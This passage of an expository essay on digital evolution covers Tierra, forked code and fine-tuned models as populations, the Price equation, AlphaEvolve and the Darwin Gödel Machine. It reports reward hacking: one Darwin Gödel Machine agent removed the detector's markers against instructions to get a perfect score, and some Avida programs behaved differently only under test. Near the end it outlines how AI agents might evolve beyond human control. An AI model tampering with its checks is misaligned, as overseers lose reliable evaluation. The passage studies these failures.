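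Ray thought evolution needed a more complex environment than one affordable computer could provide. In 1994 the California Academy of Sciences reported his estimate that a single machine complex enough would cost $300 million. Volunteers could instead donate spare processor time on their own machines. Tierra would run in the background and pause whenever someone was using the computer, so the processor time available to the organisms would vary by place and hour. An organism that could find idle machines would have an advantage.

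The experiment was modelled on the origin of multicellular life. In *Evolution of Complexity*, Ray describes a starting organism with ten "cells", each a separate thread executing a shared program. Two of the cells copied the program. The other eight each gathered information about a different computer, then compared their results to recommend where to send the offspring. The organism had two types of cell, and Ray would count the experiment a success if a third evolved.

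Network Tierra's containment was much stricter than anything that limits a worm. Volunteers had to install a program that created a simulated computer on their machine. Ray writes in *Network Tierra FAQ* that the organisms could use only the memory this program set aside for them and could not reach the disk. They also had no direct access to network addresses. If an organism requested an address, the system replaced it with the closest match among the participating machines. A mutation could therefore change an organism's destination but not send it to a computer whose owner had not joined the experiment.

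At first, evolution made the organisms simpler. In early tests, more than 90% of the organisms that tried to move between machines were lost, and the population soon evolved to stay where it was. Ray's team later made the connections more reliable. They also began periodically killing every organism on a machine, so that a lineage that never moved would eventually die out. Even then, the sensory cells usually disappeared within a day. Organisms that sent their offspring to random machines did better because they did not use processor time to gather information.

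A programming fault was part of the explanation, because it let every organism see only about the first fifteen machines on the list. Joseph Hart, a programmer on the team, fixed this and several other faults in the sensory system, and in November 1997 the team started a new run on sixty machines at Ray's laboratory in Japan. Selection had removed the sensory cells when their information was poor, but in this run they survived because the information was useful.

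The organisms also changed in ways nobody had designed. Blakeslee, in *Computer 'Life Form' Mutates in Evolution Experiment*, reported that they tended to move to machines that were idle at night. Sections of code were sometimes duplicated, and the reproductive cells used one copy while the sensory cells used the other. Ray (1998) found that the two copies gradually diverged in structure and function, and that the organisms evolved various ways to choose a destination. Biologists consider duplication followed by divergence an important source of complexity in living things.

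A later analysis found that the work of the sensory cells had split into at least two tasks, performed by different sets of cells. This raised the number of cell types from two to three, which met Ray's measure of success. The change was functional and inherited, in programs running across real computers, but far from a Cambrian explosion. The measure is fairly weak, since cells counted as different types if they executed different instructions, and Ray notes that such differences can be trivial. Ray described digital evolution's accomplishments as still "very limited". *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* found no increase in the complexity of individual organisms in a run of the original Tierra, even though they grew longer.

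The organisms could congest the network without escaping, because their containment limited where they could run but not how much of the shared network they used. Each organism could check how old its information about other machines was and request an update. Mutations damaged this check in some organisms, which then sent far too many requests. In February 1997, after a complaint that the experiment was congesting a network, the team temporarily went back to testing within the laboratory. They removed the instruction responsible, but in a large test that August, Tierra still accounted for as much as half of the traffic in and out of some sites.

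The cost of network capacity seems to be the main reason the Tierra network project faded. The magazine Grow by Ginkgo (2021) reports that the organisms reproduced so quickly that this cost became crushing. The project had no clear end date. Its website lists the last software release as March 2004, and Ray still announces in *Welcome to the Tierra home page* that the network experiment "has begun".

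## Forked codebases and fine-tuned models as populations

Most software relies on people to copy it. They alter it and publish the result, and other people then copy that. Lewontin's conditions do not depend on who does the copying, so this software can form a Darwinian population too. It has an advantage over viruses and Tierra's organisms, because people who alter software on purpose usually produce something that works. But it is harder to tell what counts as an offspring and whether a version spreads because of its own features.

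Linux distributions are a well-documented family. A distribution is a complete operating system built around the Linux kernel, the program that controls the hardware. Debian appeared in 1993. Ubuntu started from Debian in 2004, aiming to be easier to install, and Linux Mint started from Ubuntu in 2006. Most other distributions also descend from earlier ones, usually Debian, Red Hat or Softlanding Linux System.

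### Forks, clones and packages

A fork is a copy of a codebase that someone develops separately. Pietri, Rousseau and Zacchiroli (2020) explain in *Forking Without Clicking* that the word once referred mainly to hard forks, in which part of a community leaves to build a competing product. On GitHub, a code-hosting site, it now usually means a copy that anyone can make with one click, often to prepare a small change and send it back to the original project. Ubuntu and Linux Mint are closer to hard forks, since each has its own users and releases.

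Many of the one-click forks are short-lived, so counting every fork as an offspring would exaggerate how much a project reproduces. LaBar and colleagues counted an Avida program as a replicator only if its offspring could also reproduce. A similar rule for software would count only forks that other people then fork.

Programmers also copy single files from one project into another. In *Beyond Dependencies*, Jahanshahi, Reid and Mockus (2024) looked for such copies in nearly 108 million open source projects, leaving out forks. The projects contained about 16 billion different versions of files. For each version, the team treated the first project to have it as the source and every later one as a copier. They found nearly 24 billion copies. Only 6.9% of the versions had spread to another project, but 80% of the projects contained at least one copied file.

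This method recognises only exact copies. If a programmer edits a file before saving it in the new project, the file counts as new. The figures therefore understate how much people copy and leave out altered copies, which matter most for evolution.

In *DéjàVu* (2017), Lopes and colleagues examined 4.5 million GitHub projects that were not forks. Only 85 million of the projects' files in four programming languages, fewer than one in five, were distinct. Exact duplicates ranged from 40% of files in Java to 94% in JavaScript. The team also searched for files that were at least 80% similar, which would include many edited copies.

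Most of the duplication in JavaScript came from packages, ready-made components that many projects use. Only 6% of the JavaScript projects stored packages alongside their own code, but these projects contained almost 70% of the JavaScript files.

A project usually just lists the packages it needs, and a package manager downloads them from a central collection. If one user edits a downloaded package, the next user still gets the official version, just as copies of the network program stayed the same when they fetched a master version from a server. A package can therefore reach a huge number of machines without any heredity among its copies. Heredity becomes possible when someone stores the package inside a project and edits it there, because forks of that project inherit the edits.

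Package managers may also reduce copying. Jahanshahi and colleagues found that the share of JavaScript files that people copied began to fall faster around 2010, when the package manager NPM appeared. They caution that the timing could be a coincidence.

### How to reconstruct a family tree

The best evidence of descent is version history. Git, the most widely used system for tracking changes to code, saves each change as a commit and labels it with a code calculated from its contents and history. Two repositories, or stored projects, that contain the same commit almost certainly share part of their past. Pietri and colleagues compared three ways of recognising forks among 41.4 million GitHub repositories:

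| Evidence that a repository is a fork | Repositories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub lists it as a fork | 18.5 million | 44.7% |
| It shares a commit with another repository | 20.1 million | 48.4% |
| Its complete set of files once matched another repository's | 25.3 million | 61.1% |

GitHub's list of forks misses copies made without its fork button. Several GitHub repositories contain the whole history of the Linux kernel but are not listed as its forks, because kernel developers copy the code directly with Git. *The Software Heritage Open Science Ecosystem* (2023) points out that shared commits also reveal forks that have moved to a different hosting site.

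A shared commit does not show which repository came first, and the relationships do not always form a tree, because one repository can combine the histories of two unrelated projects. All three then end up in the same family. This is probably why the largest family that Pietri and colleagues found through shared commits was 17 times the size of the largest on GitHub's list. When they grouped repositories only if they had the same first commit, the giant family broke up. But 13.3 million repositories then belonged to more than one group, because their histories had more than one first commit.

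Resemblance between files is weaker evidence of copying. Lopes and colleagues inspected 20 pairs of similar files and found that most came from code-generating tools. Two such files can look alike because the same tool generated both, even if nobody copied one from the other.

AI models usually have no comparable record of every change. Researchers can rely on what developers declare about a model's origin, or they can compare how models behave. *LLM DNA* (2025) represents each language model's behaviour as a list of numbers and builds a tree of models from the distances between these lists. Without using release dates, the method placed older models before newer ones in most cases, including Meta's Llama 2 before Llama 3.

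Such a tree does not necessarily show copying. Llama 3 inherited methods and probably data from Llama 2, but Meta trained it from scratch rather than starting from Llama 2's weights. The procedure also produces a tree from any set of distances, even if some models have several parents.

### Families of models on Hugging Face

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) is the largest study of declared descent, covering 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A trained model consists mainly of weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Developers can fine-tune a model by training it further on new data. They can also quantise it (store the weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper machines), add a small set of extra weights called an adapter, or merge several models into one.

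People who upload a derived model can name its parent, and Laufer and colleagues used these declarations to build family trees. One tree starts with a language model from IBM and contains 147 models over five generations. IBM's model had eighteen children, five of them fine-tuned and the rest quantised. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, had children.

To measure resemblance, the team compared the models' metadata, which are short labels for such things as licence, language and task. They counted the terms in each model's metadata and gave more weight to rare terms, because two models that share an unusual label have more in common than two that share a very common one. This gave a vector v for each model, and the similarity of models 1 and 2 was

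similarity = (v1 · v2) / (|v1| |v2|).

The value is 1 if the weighted terms occur in the same proportions and 0 if the models have no terms in common. The main results were the same when the team used two other measures, and when it used model cards (the documents that describe each model) instead of metadata.

Fine-tuned models in the same family were much more alike than models paired at random, but siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which is the opposite of what random mutation would produce. Suppose a parent has ten labels and each of two children replaces two of them. If they replace different labels, each child shares eight with the parent but only six with its sibling. If they make the same two replacements, each child still shares eight with the parent but all ten with its sibling. Laufer and colleagues conclude that changes are frequent and tend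 to go in the same direction.

They found a direction in each of the traits they examined:

- **Licences:** In 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs, the child had a different licence. The changes tended to lead from restrictive or commercial licences, such as those for Llama and Google's Gemma, to licences that allow almost any use or that require derived works to stay open. The team could arrange the 20 most common licences in an order that 84% of the changes followed. With random changes, no order would account for much more than half.
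- **Languages:** Children listed fewer languages than their parents, and the changes mostly led towards English.
- **Documentation:** A parent's model card was about twice as long as its child's, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of derived models had cards with wording that indicates automatic generation.

These results are good evidence that people describe related models in similar ways, but weaker evidence about the models themselves. Fine-tuning copies the weights, while the labels come from the uploader or the uploader's software. If two developers use the same software, their models may get the same labels even if the models behave differently. A model that lists only English may still handle other languages that its parent listed, because it started from the same weights. Some of the new licences appear to breach the terms of the parent's licence, so they were clearly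 not inherited.

### Selection and editing in the Price equation

Laufer and colleagues suggest that the directions reveal "environmental pressures" on models. These pressures may not be natural selection, because a trait can become more common in two ways. Models that have it may leave more offspring, or developers may add it when they make a new version. The Price equation separates these effects into two terms, the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, and the average difference between offspring and their parents. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls these terms selection and transmission.

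Three hypothetical codebases depend on 10, 20 and 30 packages. People fork the first once, the second twice and the third three times, and every fork drops four dependencies.

1. The three originals have 20 dependencies on average. They leave six forks, or two each on average, so their values of w (forks divided by the average) are 0.5, 1 and 1.5.
2. If the forks were exact copies, they would have 10, 20, 20, 30, 30 and 30 dependencies. The average would be 23.33, so selection adds 3.33.
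3. Every fork drops four dependencies, so editing subtracts 4.
4. The forks have 19.33 dependencies on average, which is 0.67 fewer than the originals.

The codebases with the most dependencies had the most forks, but editing removed enough dependencies that the average number still fell. Someone who saw only the averages might wrongly conclude that codebases with few dependencies were spreading better.

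The originals usually remain in use after people fork them. If the next generation includes the three originals as well as the six forks, selection raises the average by only 2.22 and editing lowers it by 2.67, for a net fall of 0.44. The result therefore depends on whether a surviving original counts as one of its own offspring.

The directions of change that Laufer and colleagues report belong to the second term because they are differences between parents and children. Licences could become more permissive in every family even if all models left the same number of offspring. The pressures may well be real, but they act on the developers who choose the labels, and these results do not show selection among models.

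The study does not calculate the selection term, but its figures for model cards allow a rough guess. If a parent's card is twice as long as its child's and the difference is 5,000 characters, the average parent in these pairs has a card of about 10,000 characters, compared with an average of 3,576 for all cards on the site. Models with long cards therefore seem to leave more offspring, although each new generation has shorter cards. The estimate is crude because a few extremely long cards, the longest with 18 million characters, distort the averages.

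Even an exact figure would not show that long cards cause a model to have more offspring. Well-known companies may write longer cards but attract more developers for other reasons. As Gardner stresses, the equation follows from its definitions and does not predict anything. It measures whether a trait correlates with reproductive success, and finding the cause requires other evidence.

### Software with several parents

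In its usual form, the Price equation assigns each offspring to exactly one parent, but software often has several. According to *Impacting the bioscience progress by backporting software for Bio-Linux* (2013), Ubuntu kept taking software from Debian's current development versions and sent bug fixes back, and many people worked on both. Code therefore passed in both directions between ancestor and descendant.

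The same paper describes Bio-Linux, a distribution for biologists, as Ubuntu's daughter and Debian's granddaughter. But Bio-Linux 6 was based on the 2010 version of Ubuntu, and Bio-Linux 7 on the 2012 version, so Bio-Linux 7 arguably has two parents, the newer Ubuntu and the previous Bio-Linux.

Populations can evolve when offspring have two parents, as sexual species do. Laufer and colleagues compare merging models to sexual reproduction, but left merges out of their analysis of resemblance, partly because merges were much rarer than other kinds of descent. The comparison is loose, because in many species each parent contributes half of an offspring's genes, but a merged codebase can take nearly everything from one parent and a single file from another.

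*A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (Borgstede, 2025) extends the equation to such cases by weighting each parent by its share of the offspring. Suppose codebase A has 10 dependencies and codebase B has 30, with none in common. One developer merges them and keeps all 40, and another makes an exact fork of B. The average number of dependencies rises from 20 to 35. If A and B each count as half a parent of the merged codebase, selection accounts for 5 of the increase and transmission for 10. If A counts as a quarter of a parent and B as three quarters, selection and transmission each account for 7.5.

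The codebases are the same in both calculations, so the amount of selection depends on how one divides the parentage. Counting shared lines might give one division and counting shared functions another. Borgstede acknowledges that a parent's influence is often hard to measure in cultural transmission, and software poses a similar problem. The choice of division hardly matters for a fork that takes nearly everything from one source, but for a project assembled from dozens of others, the split between selection and editing may be largely arbitrary.

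### Popularity and fitness

A codebase may be forked many times for reasons that have little to do with its own features. Jahanshahi and colleagues distinguish three influences on whether people copy a file: how many developers come across it, how suitable it is for copying, and how much the receiving project needs it. Only the second is a property of the file itself. If the first explains most of the differences in how often files are copied, success depends mainly on a file's location rather than its intrinsic traits, which makes the population less Darwinian on Godfrey-Smith's scheme.

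The evidence from copied files is mixed. Large projects made up 1% of all projects but were the source of 32% of the copied file versions. The number of files in a project was by far the best predictor of whether it was the source of at least one copied file. GitHub stars, which users award to projects they like, added almost no predictive power once the model included the numbers of files, authors and forks. However, forks are also a sign of popularity, and the test treats a project whose file spread once the same as one whose files spread a million times, so popularity could still explain the most widely copied files.

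The known traits of files also explain little about which files people copy. Age, programming language and whether a file was text or binary (such as an image or compiled program) together improved a predictive model's fit by less than 3%. None of these traits measures how well the code works, so quality may still matter.

Popularity is a poor guide to an AI model's performance. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (2026) tested more than 2,000 models from Hugging Face, comparing only fine-tuned models with a common ancestor so that they needed the same computing power to run. Every family included little-used models that performed better overall than the popular base versions.

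This does not rule out selection, because fitness is the expected number of copies, and a worse model can have higher fitness if developers find it easier to use. *Learning From the Best* (2026) looked at about 67,000 models on the site and found 28 features associated with the number of downloads. Clear documentation might itself lead people to choose a model, and a later version could inherit that documentation. But the features could also be signs of an experienced or famous developer.

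Downloads are an imperfect measure of reproduction. They include automated requests from scripts and applications, and most people who download a model may never publish a new version. The results hardly changed when the researchers removed the most-downloaded 1% of models, but this does not correct the counts for the rest. The number of published descendants would be a better measure of fitness. To separate the effect of a model's traits from that of its developer's fame, researchers could upload equivalent models under well-known and unknown names and compare how many descendants each leaves.

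### Which of these populations are Darwinian

A project can improve for decades without reproducing. Debian is still releasing new versions 33 years after the first. *Evolution in the Debian GNU/Linux software network* (2020) tracks the dependencies among its packages across releases and finds that they became more entangled. Several measures of the network levelled off around the time Ubuntu appeared, and the paper suggests that feedback between the two distributions may have made Debian more robust.

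Debian's releases evolve in the everyday sense of gradual change, but there is no selection among them. If each release counts as the only offspring of the one before, every generation has a single parent, so the covariance in the Price equation is zero and all of the change comes from editing. If Debian counts as one long-lived individual instead, the releases are stages in its life. The many installed copies do not introduce selection among releases as long as they take their updates from Debian and do not pass on their own alterations.

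Packages from a central collection are not Darwinian either, for the same reason, and neither are forks that disappear once the original project adopts their changes.

Linux distributions are a marginal case. They vary, new ones inherit most of their code, and they compete for users and for volunteers' time. Some die out, as the Debian descendant CrunchBang did after its developer stopped work in 2015. But they are few compared with the organisms in an Avida population, so chance has more influence, and they continually exchange code. Their success also depends on things a fork does not inherit, such as the company that pays for Ubuntu's development. Projects assembled from many sources are even more marginal, because it is unclear what their parents are.

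Fine-tuned models with one parent are the clearest case. A child starts from its parent's weights, so it can inherit what the parent does, including changes made in earlier generations. Developers can choose which of many siblings to build on, and some lineages on Hugging Face are nearly 40 generations deep. Variation and heredity are therefore well established. Some models also leave far more descendants than others. Their abilities, size and ease of use probably contribute to this, but nobody has measured how much each matters. These families may become harder to separate, because Laufer and colleagues expect that nearly all the models on the site could end up in a single connected network if merging becomes common enough.

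## Breeding programs and leaving them to natural selection

People make all the copies of the fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, but nobody decides which families of models should spread. In Avida's reward experiments it was the other way round: the programs copied themselves, but researchers decided which calculations earned extra processor time. Who makes the copies and who sets the standard of success are therefore separate questions. Together they give four combinations:

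| | People or other software make the copies | Programs copy themselves |
|---|---|---|
| People set the standard | Genetic algorithms | Avida with rewards for computation |
| Nobody sets a common standard | Downloaded AI models | Tierra |

Breeding and natural selection differ in the standard for selection, not in how the copying is done. A farmer who picks the best bull is breeding cattle, even though the cattle do the reproducing.

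Avida has features of both natural selection and breeding. As in natural selection, the system never picks parents, and a program that computes perfectly but cannot copy itself leaves no offspring. But the researchers' list of rewards works much like a breeder's fitness function, and the rewards can outweigh the disadvantage of slower copying. Avida is therefore closer to breeding when it uses these rewards, and closer to natural selection, like Tierra, when programs can gain only by copying faster.

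Ray's rules for Tierra also affected which programs spread, but they did not specify what a successful program should do.

Whether downloaded models are bred or naturally selected is also open to dispute. A developer chooses every model that gets copied, so one could call this breeding by thousands of breeders. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for a similar case, in which people breed from their best dogs without planning to change the breed. But the developers want different things, and most are not trying to shape later generations, so their preferences are part of the environment in which models succeed or fail. If they all picked the top model on the same leaderboard, the process would be much closer to breeding.

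### How an evolutionary algorithm works

An evolutionary algorithm breeds candidate solutions to a problem. Genetic algorithms are a common kind, which store each candidate as a string of symbols. To find a controller that makes a legged robot walk, for example, an algorithm might work like this:

1. It creates a population of controllers, often at random.
2. It scores each controller with the fitness function, in this case how far the robot walks in a simulation before falling.
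3. It chooses parents, favouring controllers with higher scores.
4. It copies the parents and makes random changes to the copies, sometimes combining parts of two parents.
5. It replaces some or all of the old population with the offspring and returns to step 2.

The controllers contain no code for copying themselves. Their scores also differ from their fitness, meaning the number of copies each is expected to leave. If the algorithm keeps only the best tenth of the population and copies each of them ten times, a controller just below the cut leaves no copies, even if its robot walked almost as far as the robot of a controller just above it.

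### Language models that write the variants

Random changes are an inefficient way to improve ordinary code, so several recent systems have a language model write the variants instead. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is the best known. Its user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and scores it. AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle:

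1. It picks some of the better programs from its database and puts them in a prompt.
2. A language model proposes changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs and scores the new programs.
4. The database stores the better ones as possible parents.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a search for a network of 50 points that has as many links as possible but no loops of three or four links. An ordinary search would add or remove one link at a time. AlphaEvolve can instead evolve programs that search for such networks. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and its score is that of the best network it finds. A call to a language model is slow and uses far more computing than a single attempt at a network, but one call can lead to millions of attempts.

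According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system matched the best known solutions to about 75% of more than 50 open mathematical problems and improved on them for 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, fewer than the previous best method, from 1969, required. Google uses another program the system found to schedule work in its data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

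Users can also guide the search with hints. In one problem, the aim was to leave as many points as possible out of a set of q² points while keeping a certain geometric property. AlphaEvolve at first left out only about q log q points. When the researchers told it that a set omitting about q^(3/2) points existed, it soon found sets that omitted roughly that many. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

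It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from selection. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) analysed 121 runs of four similar systems, each with 100 rounds of search. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, but structural changes were more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines that the language models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same run. The best program was typically only four to six generations from the starting program, and most of the search went into branches that contributed nothing to the best program.

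By comparison, the Avida lineage took 111 steps to reach its hardest function. A language model can change many lines at once, so a short lineage can still contain large changes. But selection has had few chances to build one improvement on another, and some of the improvement may come from what the language model learned in training.

### Agents that edit their own code

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) bred coding agents that write their own successors, unlike the evolving programs in AlphaEvolve. A coding agent combines a language model with ordinary software that gives the model instructions and tools, such as a text editor. The software evolved while the language model stayed the same.

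The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues used tests instead. Their system starts with one agent and adds to an archive of variants:

1. It chooses a parent from the archive. Agents with higher scores are more likely to become parents, and agents that already have many children are less likely to. Every agent keeps some chance.
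2. The parent examines records of its own test results and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, producing a child.
4. The system tests the child on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in a sample from SWE-bench, a test based on problems in real software projects, compared with 20% for the original agent. The success rate on Polyglot, a test that covers several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. It rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, so the search score exaggerated the improvement. Such exaggeration is expected when a system picks the best of many agents by their scores on the same tasks.

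The gains carried over to another test and another language model. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, about twice as many as the original agent did. With a newer language model, it solved 59.5% of a set of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19% for the original agent using the same model.

Keeping weaker agents also helped. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, much as some harmful mutations preceded EQU in Avida. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest working agent, a bad change made later improvements harder. When the original agent wrote all the changes, the gains soon levelled off.

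Later systems use the archive differently. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure based on all of an agent's descendants. Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026) noticed in *The View from Nowhere* that the agents in one run had together solved nine more of 60 tasks than the best agent alone. Their system therefore compares the successes and failures of the whole population before editing a parent. It reached 72.1% on SWE-bench and 96.7% on Polyglot. It used newer language models than the Darwin Gödel Machine, so these figures do not show how much better its method is. An earlier method with the same models scored 3.2 and 5.9 percentage points lower.

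A Darwin Gödel Machine agent writes its child's code but does not control its own reproduction. A program that the agents cannot change chooses the parents, runs the tests and maintains the archive. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents could eventually improve this program too, but they left it fixed because of the computing it would require.

### Language models in Core War

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to breed programs for Core War. Random mutation works badly in redcode, the game's language. The researchers gave the model a short manual and a program, and asked it to change the program in ways that might improve it.

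Programs earned points for surviving. At every step of a battle, those still running split a fixed number of points equally, and the points for the battle added up to the number of programs in it. If one of two programs shut the other down halfway through, it would get 1.5 points, 0.5 for the first half and 1 for the second, and the loser would get 0.5.

The team first bred a separate program against each of 294 human-written programs. Together, the bred programs beat or tied with 96.3% of the human-written ones. But each one alone beat or tied with only 27.9% on average, because it had adapted to a single opponent.

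In another experiment, each new program competed against the winners of earlier rounds. These programs became better at beating human-written opponents they had never faced. Across 96 runs, their results against those opponents also became more alike, though their code did not. The trend was weak, but it suggests that selection acted on what the programs did and that different code could produce similar results.

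These contests are still a form of breeding, because the researchers' software selects which programs to keep and modify. They resemble natural selection in that the programs compete directly and their opponents keep changing. Some programs also copy themselves around the memory during a battle, but those copies vanish when the battle ends and matter only if they improve the score.

People set the tests in all these systems because they want useful programs. They also use tests because a language model's suggestions are often no better than the original program, and an automatic score can sort through hundreds or thousands of them. The programs also cannot reproduce without the surrounding software, which needs some rule for choosing parents. If the software chose parents at random, the population would change only through drift and the language model's edits.

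### When a test rewards the wrong thing

Breeding may not produce what the breeder wants, because selection acts on what the test measures. Lehman and colleagues collected dozens of examples of this. In one, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, and scored them by their average speed over ten seconds. Tall, rigid creatures evolved that fell over, since falling from a height gave them a high speed. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before measuring its movement.

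GenProg breeds corrected versions of faulty programs and scores them by the number of tests they pass. The tests for a sorting program checked whether its output was in order. One evolved version returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. In a different experiment, a program deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the scoring code then gave every program perfect marks.

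Charles Ofria ran into a subtler problem in Avida when he wanted to study how programs become robust to mutations without also evolving to copy themselves faster. He had the system measure each mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and delete any that copied faster than their parents. Copying speeds stayed level at first but then began to rise.

The test environment always supplied the same inputs. Programs had evolved that stopped copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and copied themselves quickly everywhere else. When Ofria made the test inputs as varied as the normal ones, programs evolved that performed speed-raising calculations only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still benefit from them afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along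 lineages and removing any program that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

Deleting mutants that copied quickly during testing gave an advantage to those that copied quickly only at other times. The programs did not need to understand the test for this to happen. The Z80 programs that stopped early only during their test are a similar case.

Lehman and colleagues chose these stories because they were surprising, so the collection does not show how often such failures happen. Such failures also occur in systems that use language models. Zhang and colleagues tried to breed agents that would not invent the results of tools they had never run. The software inserted markers whenever an agent really used a tool, and a detector looked for these markers in the language model's own text, where they would indicate an invented result. After only two modifications, one agent got a perfect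 score because it had removed the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, and the detector could no longer find invented results. Another agent did reduce the problem, but scored lower.

AlphaEvolve also exploited weak evaluators. Some evaluators tested only a limited number of points to decide whether a condition held everywhere, leaving the gaps between them untested. Better tests can fix such faults once someone notices them, but a high score alone does not reveal them.

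### How quickly a population reaches the right or wrong target

Lo and Zhao (2026) analyse this problem with a mathematical model in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. To illustrate the model with the small network program, suppose each copy tries to reach other machines through either channel A or channel B. Every night a firewall closes one channel across the whole network, leaving A open with probability p and B open with probability 1 − p. A copy that tries the open channel leaves m new copies, and one that tries the closed channel leaves none. Let f be the share of a lineage that tries A.

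The lineage grows by a factor of mf when A is open and m(1 − f) when B is open. Its average logarithmic growth is

ln m + p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f),

which is highest when f = p. If A is open 60% of the time, the best strategy is for 60% of the copies to try A. If all of them tried A, the expected number of copies would be higher, but the lineage would die out on the first night that A was closed. Fitness in the sense of expected copies is therefore a poor guide here, because every member of the lineage faces the same conditions at once.

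Lo and Zhao call the growth lost through a poor choice of f the growth regret:

regret = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

This formula is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares how often each channel is open with how often the lineage tries it.

For example, let p = 0.6 and m = 2. A lineage with f = 0.6 is multiplied by 1.2 when A is open and by 0.8 when B is open, so its average logarithmic growth is about 0.020. A lineage with f = 0.4 is multiplied by 0.8 when A is open and by 1.2 when B is open, so its average is −0.061. The regret is the difference, 0.081. If both lineages start at the same size, the poorly adapted one will typically be less than half as large as the other after ten nights.

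Now suppose that p has just risen from 0.4 to 0.6. Most copies still have f = 0.4, but one in 10,000 already has f = 0.6. Lo and Zhao compare three ways for the population to adapt:

- In Darwinian evolution, neither lineage changes its behaviour, and the better-adapted one gradually replaces the other.
- In Lamarckian evolution, the poorly adapted lineage also learns. It closes a fraction λ of the gap between f and p in every generation, and its offspring inherit the improvement.
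- In agent-directed evolution, the poorly adapted lineage generates several variants before it learns, and an evaluator keeps the best. The agent decides how many variants to try.

The table gives the results when λ is 0.1 and the agent tries one variant per generation. Each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half. The long-run rate measures how fast regret shrinks. Δ is the initial regret, 0.081, and G is the average gain from search.

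| Mechanism | Long-run rate | Generations until 1% of the regret remains |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 2Δ = 0.16 | 145 |
| Lamarckian | −2 ln(1 − λ) = 0.21 | 22 |
| Agent-directed | −2 ln(1 − λ) + 2G = 0.82 | 6.2 |

Lo and Zhao prove that this ranking holds in the long run if λ is greater than 1 − e^(−Δ), or 0.078 in this example. If λ were 0.05, the Lamarckian rate would fall to 0.10, below the Darwinian rate. Learning would still remove 99% of the regret in about 45 generations, because it does not depend on a rare lineage spreading. Darwinian evolution would overtake it only when very little regret remained.

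The ranking depends heavily on the model's assumptions that every variant moves in the right direction and that the evaluator always identifies the best one. Under these assumptions, agent-directed evolution is Lamarckian evolution with an extra step that can only help, so it has to be faster per generation. In practice, edits often make a program worse, and generating and testing them takes time and money.

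Suppose instead that the evaluator is faulty and rewards f = 0.8, although the best value is still 0.6. Search and learning then move the lineage towards 0.8. Trying more variants gets it there faster but does not correct the target. As f rises from 0.4, the lineage's score keeps improving. Its true regret falls from 0.081 to zero at f = 0.6, then climbs to 0.105 as f approaches 0.8, which leaves the lineage worse adapted than when it started.

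In the model, natural selection eventually corrects the population, because the rare lineage with f = 0.6 keeps growing faster than the lineage with the value of f that the evaluator rewards. The correction takes longest when the evaluator's error is small. If the evaluator rewarded f = 0.5, the remaining regret would be 0.020, and the better-adapted lineage would need about 450 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population.

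Lo and Zhao compare the faulty evaluator to the one in the Darwin Gödel Machine that the agent defeated by removing the markers. But the Darwin Gödel Machine has no natural selection to correct such a fault, because the same test scores guide the choice of parents throughout the archive. People found the fault by inspecting the code.

The model also assumes that the true objective is whatever makes a lineage grow fastest. Outside the model, the programs that spread best may not be the ones their developers or users want. Natural selection could then correct an evaluator's mistake about which programs spread best while moving the population further from what people intended.

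## Whether AI agents could evolve outside human control

In the breeding systems above, people or tests that people wrote decide which programs leave copies. Several researchers worry that this control will not last for AI agents, which are AI models equipped to carry out tasks on their own, such as writing software or running a marketing campaign. Selection might then favour the agents that spread best, whatever else they do. The argument has five steps:

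1. AI systems differ from one another.
2. New systems inherit traits from earlier ones.
3. Some of these traits lead to more copies than others.
4. Nobody controls which traits spread.
5. Without that control, selection favours systems that promote their own spread, even at people's expense.

The first three steps are Lewontin's conditions, and AI systems can meet them. Fine-tuned models on Hugging Face differ from one another and inherit traits from the models they were built from. Some leave far more descendants than others, probably in part because of their traits. People disagree about whether humans will lose control over which traits spread, and about what selection would favour if they did.

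### Competition as the selecting force

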